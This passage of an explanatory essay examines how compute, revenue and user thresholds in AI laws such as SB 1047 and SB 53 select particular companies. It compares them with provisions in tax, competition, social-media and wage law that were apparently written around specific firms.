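# Thresholds in AI law that capture or exempt particular companies

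## How a legal threshold selects companies

Laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence usually apply only above a coverage threshold, which may be an amount of computation used to train a model, a company's yearly revenue or spending, or a number of users. Companies that exceed the threshold, or whose models do, have duties such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Those below it have fewer duties or none. Lawmakers used such thresholds long before they regulated AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group advising the state's governor, cites American labour law, which exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, and banking law, under which the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

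AI is unusual in how few companies are near the top of the field. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American companies are building the most powerful systems. With so few companies, a modest change in a legal threshold can add or drop one that legislators know by name.

### Training compute

A developer trains a model by running data through it many times and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small values. Because the totals are so large, lawmakers write them as powers of ten. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or ten times 10^25.

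People often confuse FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 20,000 such chips would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips sometimes wait for data.

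There are two ways to work out the total, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out both:

- From the hardware: number of chips × top speed × training time × share of top speed achieved.
- From the model: 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and four on the way back, when the training program works out the corrections.

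Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The first estimate is also consistent with Meta's hardware. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a top speed near 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed (an assumed figure, in the middle of the normal range), they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

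When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. That hardly matters for a model far above the threshold, but it matters a good deal for one close to it. For a model close to the threshold, the law's definition of which operations count can also determine whether the company is covered. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on general data. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, and leave out abandoned experiments. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 20 percent of that amount for later refinement, its model falls below a 10^26 threshold under the first definition but exceeds it under the second, at 1.08 × 10^26.

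### Why lawmakers use compute and revenue

Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous models, but nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet, so they use compute as a stand-in. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that all these relationships are only approximate and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Their case for using it is mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. Tests of a model's capabilities track risk better, but can only be run once the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter, then use later tests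 to determine which safety measures a developer must take.

The main evidence against compute comes from "reasoning" models, which gain much of their skill from later training and from working longer on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, which beat many of the leading models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below 10^26. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, reply that for any fixed amount of thinking time, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. Both points can be right, since compute seems to rank models fairly well when developers build them by similar methods at around the same time, but badly when the methods or years differ. It is therefore better for identifying the largest current models than for marking a fixed level of danger.

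Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to bear costs. A firm with large sales can pay for lawyers, outside testers and people to write reports. When a California Assembly committee added a revenue test to SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, it said it wanted "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". But revenue is a very poor measure of what a company's models can do, since a young laboratory can raise billions from investors while selling almost nothing.

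A high compute threshold also spares smaller developers, because big training runs are expensive. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that this exemption is automatic. But it weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated the chip cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, and reported that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. If that continues, the same run will cost about $35 million two years later, and firms with smaller budgets will start to cross the threshold. A threshold set in dollars of training cost has the opposite effect, because developers can train a bigger model each year without crossing it.

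### What each kind of threshold measures

| Threshold | What it measures | What it attaches to | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations that go into training one model | The model, and through it the developer | The developer; a cloud provider or regulator with access to hardware records |
| Training cost | Money that goes into training one model | The model, and through it the developer | The developer and its auditors, if the law settles how to price the chips |
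| Company revenue | Yearly sales, sometimes including affiliates | The company | Auditors and tax authorities; anyone, if the firm publishes accounts |
| AI spending | Yearly outlay on AI research or computing | The company | The company and its auditors; outsiders seldom see it as a separate figure |
| Number of users | People who use a model or service in a given period | The model or service | The operator; outsiders can mostly only estimate |

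A model threshold can exempt a developer's smaller models even when they are the risky ones, whereas a company threshold can cover everything the firm does, including how it guards its research secrets and what it runs internally without releasing. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer company thresholds for this reason, and offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They also expect company spending to change more slowly than model design, so legislators would have to revise the number less often. The difficulty would then be defining AI research. A conglomerate with AI in its search engine, phones and warehouses would have much more room to dispute what counts than a specialist laboratory would.

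The measures also differ in when a developer knows them. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer can usually estimate compute confidently by the last two weeks before the main training run. It can look up last year's revenue at any time. It learns its user numbers only after release, which is too late to trigger any duty about how to train the model.

The table shows who could do the checking, but far less checking happens in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews three jurisdictions and finds that all rely on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns about the risks of self-assessment, citing an earlier AI rule in New York under which firms decided for themselves whether they were covered and hardly any complied.

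### Five invented firms

Suppose a country has five AI developers. Alder is a conglomerate with an AI division, Birch is a large AI laboratory, and Cedar is a well-funded start-up. Dogwood builds smaller models very efficiently. Elm sells an app that runs on its own modest model.

| Firm | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $200 billion | 900 million |
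| Birch | 5 × 10^26 | $12 billion | 600 million |
| Cedar | 1.5 × 10^26 | $80 million | 2 million |
| Dogwood | 4 × 10^25 | $600 million | 150 million |
| Elm | 2 × 10^24 | $3 billion | 50 million |

The legislature is considering three thresholds: compute above 10^26, revenue above $500 million, or more than 100 million users.

A compute threshold of 10^26 covers Alder, Birch and Cedar. Lowering it to 10^25 would add Dogwood. Raising it to 2 × 10^26 would exempt Cedar, and raising it to 4 × 10^26 would leave only Birch covered.

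A revenue threshold of $500 million covers every company except Cedar. Raising it to $1 billion also exempts Dogwood, and raising it to $20 billion leaves only Alder covered. To cover Cedar, the legislature would have to set the threshold below $80 million, which would cover all five companies.

The user threshold covers Alder, Birch and Dogwood. Lowering it to 45 million users would add Elm, and raising it to 200 million would remove Dogwood.

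Legislatures can also combine tests. A law that applies only to firms meeting both the 10^26-operation compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold would cover only Alder and Birch. If Alder then moved its AI division into a subsidiary with $100 million in sales, the law would cover only Birch. An affiliate aggregation rule, which counts the revenue of companies under common control together, would keep Alder's developer covered.

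To judge whether a threshold is good, the legislature also needs to know something about risk. Suppose independent testers find that models from Birch, Cedar and Dogwood can help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, and that models from Alder and Elm cannot. The 10^26 threshold is then over-inclusive, because it covers Alder, which does not pose the risk, and under-inclusive, because it misses Dogwood, which does. The user threshold also has one error of each kind, because it covers Alder and misses Cedar. The combined test covers Alder and misses both Cedar and Dogwood, so exempting the poorer firm leaves a model that poses the risk outside the law.

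No single cut-off in the table classifies all five developers correctly, because Alder, which is harmless, outranks Cedar, which is risky, in every column. The best available cut-off is compute above 10^25, which captures all three risky firms but also Alder. With fifty developers, that lower threshold would probably capture many more harmless ones. Any threshold produces some errors of this kind. Arnold and Bernardo compare it to a speed limit, where governments pick a number even though little changes between 65 and 66 miles per hour.

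### Four ways to pick a target

A legislature can decide which firms a law covers in several ways. It can name a firm, as in "Birch shall file a safety plan." It can write a description that fits only one firm, such as "any developer with a training run above 4 × 10^26 and between 500 and 700 million users". It can set a general numerical threshold and cover whichever firms meet it. Or it can list criteria and let a regulator designate firms or models one at a time.

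Real laws mix these. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model above a compute figure (10^25 FLOP) is presumed to belong to the most heavily regulated class, and the European Commission can also place a model there if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the number of business and end users among the criteria. Designation can therefore cover a company like Dogwood that a compute threshold misses, but it makes the law less predictable because a firm cannot work out its own position from a single figure.

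"Compute above 4 × 10^26" reads like a general rule, but in the example it covers only Birch. A class is open if companies can join it as they grow or change, and closed if its membership is fixed on the day the law passes. "Developers above 4 × 10^26" is open, because Alder will join with its next big run. "Developers that had passed 10^26 by 1 January 2026" is closed, even though it also contains a number. It permanently covers Alder, Birch and Cedar, and Dogwood will never have the same duties, however large it grows. A list of names is also closed, unless the law lets an agency add to it.

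A threshold's wording also determines whether a firm can leave the covered class. If a law covers any firm that "has trained" a model above the threshold, a firm that does one large training run stays covered even if its later runs are smaller. A test based on last year's revenue is applied again each year, so a firm can leave if its revenue falls below the threshold. Some firms may deliberately stay small to avoid coverage. Economists look for signs of this in bunching, a cluster of firms just below the threshold.

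### Intention, effect and risk

Arguments about thresholds often conflate whether the drafters intended to select certain firms, whether the law selected them in practice, and whether the selection matches the risk.

A threshold's intent, its effect and its match with risk need different evidence. Evidence of intent, if there is any, is in drafts, amendments, hearings and lobbying records. The effect can be measured by counting the companies above the threshold. The match with risk depends on what the models can do and how people use them, so drafting history can't settle it.

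The answers can also differ. A legislator who takes a threshold of 10^26 from a technical paper, with no company in mind, still selects Alder, Birch and Cedar. A legislator who chooses 4 × 10^26 out of dislike for Birch has a bad motive, but Birch really is risky according to the testers' findings. Another legislator adds a revenue test to protect Cedar, but when Alder later buys Cedar, affiliate aggregation applies and Cedar loses the protection.

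A threshold that covers five firms is not by itself proof of favouritism. If only five to ten companies work at the frontier, any rule about frontier work will cover about that many, whoever writes it. The drafters' knowledge of who would be covered doesn't prove much either. Erben and colleagues recommend choosing a compute number that catches the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because a regulator can examine only so many, and setting a number that way requires a list of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and defends company-based rules as recognising "the unique character of these firms in particular".

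The evidence of tailoring would be stronger if drafters had raised the threshold to just above one company's known figure, with no recorded technical or administrative reason, when another number would have tracked the risk equally well. Even then, an observer would need to determine whether the exempted company was dangerous.

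## Laws in other fields written around particular firms

Legislators wrote general-looking rules to fit particular companies long before they turned to AI. Some cases in tax, competition, social media and wage law are unusually well documented. The text, the numerical threshold, the affected firms and many of the politicians' remarks are public, so anyone can check the remarks against the list of firms.

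### A company described by its date of incorporation

A big tax reform affects people who have already signed contracts or started building under the old rules. Congress usually softens the effect with transition rules, which let some taxpayers keep the old treatment for a while. Most apply to everyone in a given position, such as having a binding contract before a certain date. But the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 also contained hundreds of rules written for single taxpayers or projects. One of the best known covered Phillips Petroleum, which it described as a corporation incorporated on June 13, 1917, with its principal place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma.

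The rule doesn't name the company, but it has the same effect as naming it. The class is also almost completely closed, because another oil company could grow to the same size or move its head office to Bartlesville but could not change its date of incorporation.

When a tax rule identifies a firm by its date of incorporation, the text alone is enough to show tailoring, because that date has no bearing on how much tax the firm ought to pay. Readers can't tell from the text who asked for the favour or why. Donald Barlett and James Steele of the *Philadelphia Inquirer* spent 15 months tracing the people and companies behind such descriptions, which tax lobbyists call "rifle shots", and won a Pulitzer Prize for it in 1989. Some of the rules may have been fair. A firm that spent money in reliance on the old law has a decent claim to relief, and if only one firm did so, even a fair rule will describe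 only that firm.

Congress later tried to define this kind of favour in the *Line Item Veto Act of 1996*, which let the president sign a tax or spending bill and then cancel individual items in it, including "any limited tax benefit". The Act defined that phrase partly by the number of beneficiaries. A provision qualified if it lost revenue and gave a deduction, credit, exclusion or preference to 100 or fewer beneficiaries in any fiscal year. The limit was ten for transition relief. Companies in the same corporate group counted as one beneficiary, an early form of affiliate aggregation.

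Counting beneficiaries alone would have caught every tax break for a small industry, even if nobody had meant to favour particular firms. So Congress added an exception for provisions that treated everyone in the same industry, or everyone engaged in the same activity, alike. The same test would suit AI thresholds. If a rule covers six of the nine developers that do the regulated work, somebody should be able to explain why it leaves out the other three. The Supreme Court struck the Act down in 1998 because of the cancellation power, not the definition.

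### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, or DMA, is the European Union's 2022 competition law for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It has a financial test and a user test. The financial test changed during the negotiations:

| Stage | Yearly European turnover | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2020 | €6.5 billion | €65 billion |
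| Andreas Schwab's draft report, 2021 | €10 billion | €100 billion |
| Parliament's position, 2021 | €8 billion | €80 billion |
| Final law, 2022 | €7.5 billion | €75 billion |

In the final law, a company meets the financial test if it passes either figure and offers the same core service, such as a search engine or app store, in at least three member states. The user test requires 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, the same numbers as in the proposal.

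Schwab, a German member of the European Parliament, led the Parliament's work on the bill. In 2021, PYMNTS reported his proposal to raise both financial thresholds, which would have considerably shortened the list of covered firms. Finabase's *EU should focus on top 5 tech giants* said the original draft would cover about 20 firms, but gave no source for that count. Cunningham, in *Influential MEP aims to increase the threshold for companies*, expected Schwab's thresholds to leave only a handful.

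Schwab openly wanted the law to cover Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. According to CSIS's *Guarding the Gates*, he said these five American gatekeepers were the "biggest problems" in European technology. He told the *Financial Times* that the Chinese company Alibaba might be a sixth, but that he would not add a European firm just to please President Biden. Other supporters of the law denied that it was aimed at American companies.

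Schwab's remarks are strong evidence about his draft but weaker evidence about the law, because his numbers were not adopted. The governments in the Council had kept the Commission's figures, Parliament had come down to €8 billion and €80 billion, and the negotiators settled in between, which looks like ordinary bargaining. To show that €75 billion was chosen to spare a company, one would have to find a company worth between €65 billion and €75 billion and show that the negotiators had it in mind.

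The result was still close to Schwab's list. In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta (Facebook's parent), Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In May 2024 it added Booking, which runs its main website from Amsterdam but has an American parent. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that some people see protectionism in a list with no European-owned company, but replies that Europe has no large digital platforms to include.

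The DMA's thresholds create only a presumption. A company that passes them can submit evidence that, exceptionally, its service is not an important gateway or that the company doesn't meet the law's other general criteria. The Commission accepted such arguments for Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, and did not designate Samsung at all. After longer investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with iPadOS, the system that runs Apple's tablets, which had fewer users than the threshold requires.

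ByteDance tried to rebut the presumption by arguing that its market value came mainly from its business in Asia, that its European turnover was below the threshold, and that TikTok was a challenger to established American platforms. The EU's General Court dismissed its case in July 2024. The judges found that the Commission had made some errors, but none that changed the outcome. They accepted that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed its financial capacity and its potential to make money from those users. They also reasoned that TikTok, even if it had started as a challenger, had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in Europe.

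A company could meet the financial test on either turnover or market value, and ByteDance met it only on market value. If the law had used turnover alone, the first round of designations would have included only the five American companies.

### France's tax on digital services

France's digital services tax has the fullest record of these laws, partly because a government that opposed the tax compiled it. The tax, which President Macron signed into law in July 2019, takes 3 percent of revenue from targeted online advertising and from "digital interfaces", mostly marketplaces that connect buyers with other sellers. It applies only to companies that earn at least €750 million a year from these services worldwide and at least €25 million in France.

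The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which can recommend tariffs against countries that discriminate against American business, investigated the tax at once. USTR's *Report on France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) lists 27 corporate groups that observers expected the tax to cover, 17 of them American. Eight of the nine groups expected to be covered for advertising were American, and the ninth was the French company Criteo. Of the 21 groups expected to be covered for their marketplaces and similar services, 12 were American and none was French-owned.

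French officials' public statements supported USTR's case. They called the tax the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and a government website announced it with those four companies' logos. The finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, used the hashtag #GAFA in 75 tweets between taking office and presenting the bill. He said of the thresholds, "we do not want to slow down the innovation of our start-ups". Jean-Noël Barrot, a member of the National Assembly's finance committee, said the tax would largely spare a significant share of French firms in the sector and give French start-ups an advantage over the big platforms, which were mostly foreign.

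Much of this is politics. A minister who wants to win support for a tax will name the companies that voters resent, and would probably do so however neutral the text was. A change in the drafting is better evidence of targeting in the French case than ministers' statements are. France copied its tax from a failed EU proposal and kept the €750 million worldwide threshold, but it counts only revenue from the taxed services towards that figure, whereas the EU proposal counted all of a company's revenue.

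SoLocal, a French digital advertising group, had total revenue of €755.8 million in 2017, just above the EU proposal's worldwide threshold. Its internet revenue was €635.8 million, which was below the French threshold even if all of it came from taxed services. Counting only taxed revenue also helped much larger companies whose taxed business was a small part of the whole. The telecoms company Orange had revenue of €41.4 billion in 2018, and the advertising group Publicis had €9.95 billion. Both sold targeted online advertising in France, and USTR concluded that both would probably pay nothing. The change made little difference to Google and Facebook, which earned most of their money from the taxed services.

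USTR found no public explanation for the switch in which revenue counts, or for the €25 million figure. The European Commission had said that it chose €750 million partly to match other EU tax rules, and that a size limit would ease administration. The suspicious part is therefore the wording on which revenue counts, which changed while the €750 million figure stayed the same.

The definition of taxed services also affected which firms paid. The tax covers marketplaces that take a commission on other people's sales, but not retailers that sell their own stock online. USTR pointed out that most of the big French online retailers owned their stock, whereas eBay owned none and outside sellers accounted for most of Amazon's sales. The tax also covers a ride booked through Uber, but not a ride in a French taxi company's own cab, even if the passenger books it on an app. France had an argument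 for this distinction because it justified the tax by the value that users create for platforms, but USTR called that argument unsupported.

USTR was a party to the dispute, and its report reads as one-sided. Ten of the 27 groups were not American, and seven of those ten were European. A high American share is also to be expected in markets that American companies dominate. But including a few European companies doesn't prove that the drafters were neutral. USTR quotes two European tax scholars, Johannes Becker and Joachim Englisch, on an earlier draft of the EU proposal. They wrote that the Commission had considered thresholds high enough to exclude every European firm, and had rejected them because the discrimination would have been "all too obvious". If they are right, the drafters covered a few European companies partly for appearances.

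France replied that the tax depends on what a company does and how much it earns, regardless of where it comes from. USTR recommended tariffs of up to 100 percent on $2.4 billion of French goods, and Le Maire promised to go to the World Trade Organization if they took effect, as Tax Notes reported in *France Vows Reprisals if U.S. Hits Back at Digital Services Tax* (2020). A week later he again disputed the finding of discrimination in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to VATupdate's *US, France remain at an impasse over French DST* (2020). In September 2025, France's Constitutional Council rejected Digital Classifieds France's challenge, which was based on equality before the law, and upheld the thresholds, according to KPMG's *France* (2025).

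Six weeks later the National Assembly debated whether to raise the tax, and several deputies openly said what the thresholds were for. In committee, Cazeneuve, Cazenave and colleagues had proposed raising the rate from 3 to 15 percent and the worldwide threshold from €750 million to €2 billion (*Amendement no I-CF1827*, 2025). For the full chamber, Cazeneuve, Cormier-Bouligeon and colleagues proposed a 6 percent rate with the same €2 billion threshold (*Amendement no I-655*, 2025). Neither amendment's written justification gives a reason for the higher threshold, although each ends with an assurance that the extra revenue will not weigh on "national companies".

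Lawmakers gave the reason in the debate, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mardi 28 octobre 2025* (2025). Paul Midy, a member of Macron's party, wanted a threshold of €2.5 billion "to make sure that French companies will be spared". Nathalie Coggia wanted the new rate to start only at €10 billion, and named European firms she hoped to protect, among them Criteo, Zalando and Deliveroo. Éric Coquerel, the left-wing chair of the finance committee, asked the supporters of €2 billion which companies they meant to exempt. Claire Lejeune, from Coquerel's party, answered that it was Leboncoin, a classified-advertising site popular in France, and objected that its parent was Norwegian and that the American investment firm Blackstone was buying it. She also defended the old €750 million threshold on the grounds that it came from tax rules on parent companies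 and subsidiaries.

Charles Sitzenstuhl, who had signed both of the €2 billion amendments, said at the same sitting that the tax covered all companies and was not discriminatory.

The Assembly adopted the 6 percent amendment, but the change seems to have lapsed with that version of the budget. The Sénat's *Compte rendu abrégé officiel, séance du samedi 29 novembre 2025* (2025) shows that when the upper house took up the bill, the Assembly was deemed to have rejected it. The government pushed through a final budget in early 2026. UPE06's *Les mesures fiscales de la loi de finances pour 2026* (2026), an employers' federation's summary of the budget's tax measures, lists no change to the digital tax.

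### A theme park and a bakery

Drafters can also set a general threshold and then exempt one company through a separate clause. Florida did this in 2021 with SB 7072, which restricted how social media companies could remove posts and ban users. Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed it after Twitter and other platforms removed Donald Trump. The law covered platforms with more than $100 million in yearly revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. The Florida Legislature's *FL S0006* (2022) shows that the law excluded any service run by a company that owned a theme park of at least 25 acres with a million visitors a year.

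Disney fits that description, and so does Comcast, which owns Universal Orlando, as MediaPost noted in *Florida Prohibits Social Media Platforms From Banning Political Candidates*. The bill's House sponsor, Blaise Ingoglia, admitted that the clause was there to exempt Disney, according to *Florida's "Fairness Doctrine" For the Internet Would Carve Out Disney*, published on Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade group that fought the law. The clause's purpose is clear even without that report, because owning a theme park has nothing to do with how a company moderates political speech. The timing also supports this reading, since legislators added the clause in the last days of the session, after they realised that the bill might reach one of the state's largest businesses.

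The exemption lasted less than a year. In early 2022 Disney opposed a Florida law on parental rights in education, and DeSantis asked the legislature to strip the company of its privileges. The legislature repealed the theme-park clause that April, by 24 votes to 15 in the Senate and 70 to 38 in the House, according to the Florida Senate. DeSantis, who had signed the exemption eleven months earlier, said "it was a mistake for it to be done", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DeSantis Closes Disney Tech Law Loophole Ahead of Court Hearing* (2022). Florida Politics' *Senate votes to repeal Disney Plus carve out from Big Tech law* described the repeal as a punishment.

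The repeal also suited the state's lawyers. Technology companies had sued, arguing partly that the clause discriminated between platforms based on who owned a theme park, and a judge had blocked the law. Days before the appeal hearing, Florida told the court that arguments about the clause were now moot. But in Communications Daily's *Fla. Reversal on Disney Carve-Out Shakes Up Social Media Case* (2022), Scott Wilkens, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said the repeal made it even clearer that the law existed to punish companies for their supposed politics.

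California offers a less clear case. A 2023 state law raised the minimum wage to $20 an hour at fast-food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. It exempted restaurants that were running a bakery on the premises and selling bread as a separate item on 15 September 2023, for as long as they kept doing so. Restaurants that started baking bread after that date cannot qualify.

In February 2024 Bloomberg News reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had pushed for the exemption, and that it stood to benefit Greg Flynn, a Newsom donor who owned about two dozen outlets of the bakery chain Panera in the state. Newsom's office called the story absurd, and its lawyers said Panera probably didn't qualify because it made its dough off-site. Flynn denied asking for a special exemption, though he had attended a meeting with the governor's staff about the bill. He said he would pay the higher wage.

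Their denials are somewhat plausible, because if the lawyers read the clause correctly, it did not help the company it was supposedly written for. But nobody has given a good explanation for the bread clause. Newsom had earlier attributed it to the give and take of negotiation. When legislators amended the wage law in March 2024, they kept the clause and added exemptions, including one for restaurants inside theme parks.

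### Weighing the evidence of intent

A condition unrelated to the law's purpose is the strongest evidence here. Owning a theme park doesn't affect how a company moderates content, and being incorporated in 1917 doesn't affect its ability to pay tax. In both cases the text alone shows that the drafters had a particular firm in mind. California's clause is slightly weaker evidence, because a shop that bakes and sells bread does differ from a burger counter. That difference could conceivably justify separate treatment, though the state never gave a convincing reason for it.

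An unexplained number is much weaker evidence that a law was written around particular firms. Legislators seldom explain why they picked 60 restaurants rather than 50, or €25 million rather than €30 million, and most of those choices favour nobody in particular. The lack of an explanation is more informative when legislators had a working rule available and changed it. France replaced the EU's worldwide revenue test with one that spared several large French companies, and gave no reason. Even then, the motive may have been innocent. Someone at the finance ministry may have thought it odd to tax a supermarket group for running a small online marketplace.

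A late change to a threshold means little until someone lists the companies between the old figure and the new one. Legislators often change thresholds while bargaining, and they can have recorded administrative reasons for doing so, as Congress did with bank-size thresholds. In the French debate of 2025, the companies in the gap were known. Coggia included Criteo in a list of firms with revenue above €2 billion, but a few sentences later put its revenue at nearly €2 billion. Midy's increase of half a billion euros would have left Criteo well below the threshold.

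Politicians' statements vary most in value as evidence. The slogan "GAFA tax" is weak evidence because politicians could have used it just as easily with a threshold of €100 million. Midy's sentence is far better evidence because it tied a particular number to a particular group of beneficiaries. Statements are also stronger evidence when the speaker controlled the text. Le Maire's ministry wrote the French bill, while Schwab was one of many negotiators and had to give up his figures. Statements against interest, such as Ingoglia's admission, deserve more weight than denials, which officials would issue whether or not the accusation was true. Courts have had to make similar judgments about a Maryland law aimed at Walmart and about taxes on particular newspapers.

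An amendment can also remove the evidence of a law's motive from its text while the motive remains. In April 2022 Florida removed the theme-park clause from its definition of a social media platform. Someone reading only the current statute would find two round numbers, $100 million and 100 million users, and no sign that Florida had first spared Disney and then punished it.

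## How the thresholds in American AI bills were set

American officials and legislators have rewritten their AI coverage thresholds many times since 2023, and most of the drafts are public. Almost every text sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The changes have mostly been to a second test, measured in dollars, that exempts some companies above the compute threshold or gives them lighter duties.

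### A placeholder from 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both numbers were to apply only until the department wrote its own definition, and the order gave no reason for either.

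When Biden signed the order, no released model had crossed its main threshold of 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25. The threshold is therefore hard to read as aimed at a particular firm. Officials could still guess who would cross it first, because very few companies could pay for a training run five times the size of GPT-4's.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act reuse its placeholder threshold and the definition around it, including the phrase about integer operations. In 2023, 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of every model on sale. By July 2025, a draft of SB 53 described the same figure as capturing "the current frontier of foundation model development".

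### SB 1047 adds a cost test

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill was much stricter than the executive order, requiring developers to write safety plans before training, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. The final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

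Early versions of the bill had no cost test and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if its developer used less compute. Wiener dropped that clause and added the cost test after start-ups and open-source developers objected to the bill's scope. In August he amended the bill so that companies adapting someone else's model would become responsible for the result only if they spent more than $10 million on the changes.

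The $100 million cost test would have exempted more than it seems to, because coverage would soon have depended on cost rather than compute. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and about two years later it would buy 2.9 × 10^26.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. Yet the law he signed a year later kept the same compute figure and added a revenue test.

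### SB 53: $100 million, then $500 million

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report accidents. In early July 2025 its only threshold was 10^26 operations used in training. With Wiener's agreement, the Assembly's privacy committee then added a $100 million revenue test to spare start-ups.

The committee staff's analysis of 16 July describes the revenue threshold as a figure "recently referenced by Anthropic", the company that makes the Claude models. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had published a proposal for transparency rules that suggested covering companies with yearly revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The committee adopted only the revenue test, which would have exempted a laboratory that spent billions but sold little. Anthropic's proposal would have covered that laboratory.

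Anthropic was well above the $100 million threshold, so it was not seeking an exemption for itself. A company can still gain from a rule that covers it if the rule costs its rivals more, but exempting small firms is a poor way to gain that advantage.

The committee's reasons were rather muddled. It cited the view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that compute works best as a first filter. But the same report cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general size, because small firms can build risky models and large firms in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. The bill had also contained a finding that a threshold of 10^26 "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that was right, there were hardly any struggling start-ups above the threshold to protect. The amendments that added the revenue test deleted this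 finding, as the relettering of the later findings shows.

In early September the figure rose to $500 million. In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among about a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of outside audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In that list, the committee didn't say who asked for $500 million or name any company that fell between the old figure and the new one.

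The best-documented opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the committee that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models came close to American ones at much lower cost, and quoted the expert group's warning about size tests. Their argument is a good one, even though large companies make up much of their membership and would prefer smaller rivals to carry the same duties. Since these groups publicly opposed a size test, either another opponent asked for the $500 million threshold, the groups took a different position in private, or Wiener offered it unprompted.

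The September text raised the revenue threshold fivefold, but developers below it were no longer exempt from all duties, as they had been under the July text. Every frontier developer now had some duties.

| Yearly revenue of a developer above 10^26 | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | No duties | Short report on each new model, accident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
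| $100 million to $500 million | All duties | The same lighter duties |
| Above $500 million | All duties | All duties, including a published safety framework |

Companies in the middle row gained from the change, and those in the top row lost a little. The higher figure helped independent companies, but the September text also introduced affiliate aggregation, which extended coverage to more corporate subsidiaries. For example, a laboratory with $50 million in sales and a giant parent company was exempt under the July version and fully covered under the September one.

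Newsom signed the bill later that month, and it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had supported it and praised its "exemptions for smaller companies" in a letter to the committee.

### The quarrel over company-wide revenue

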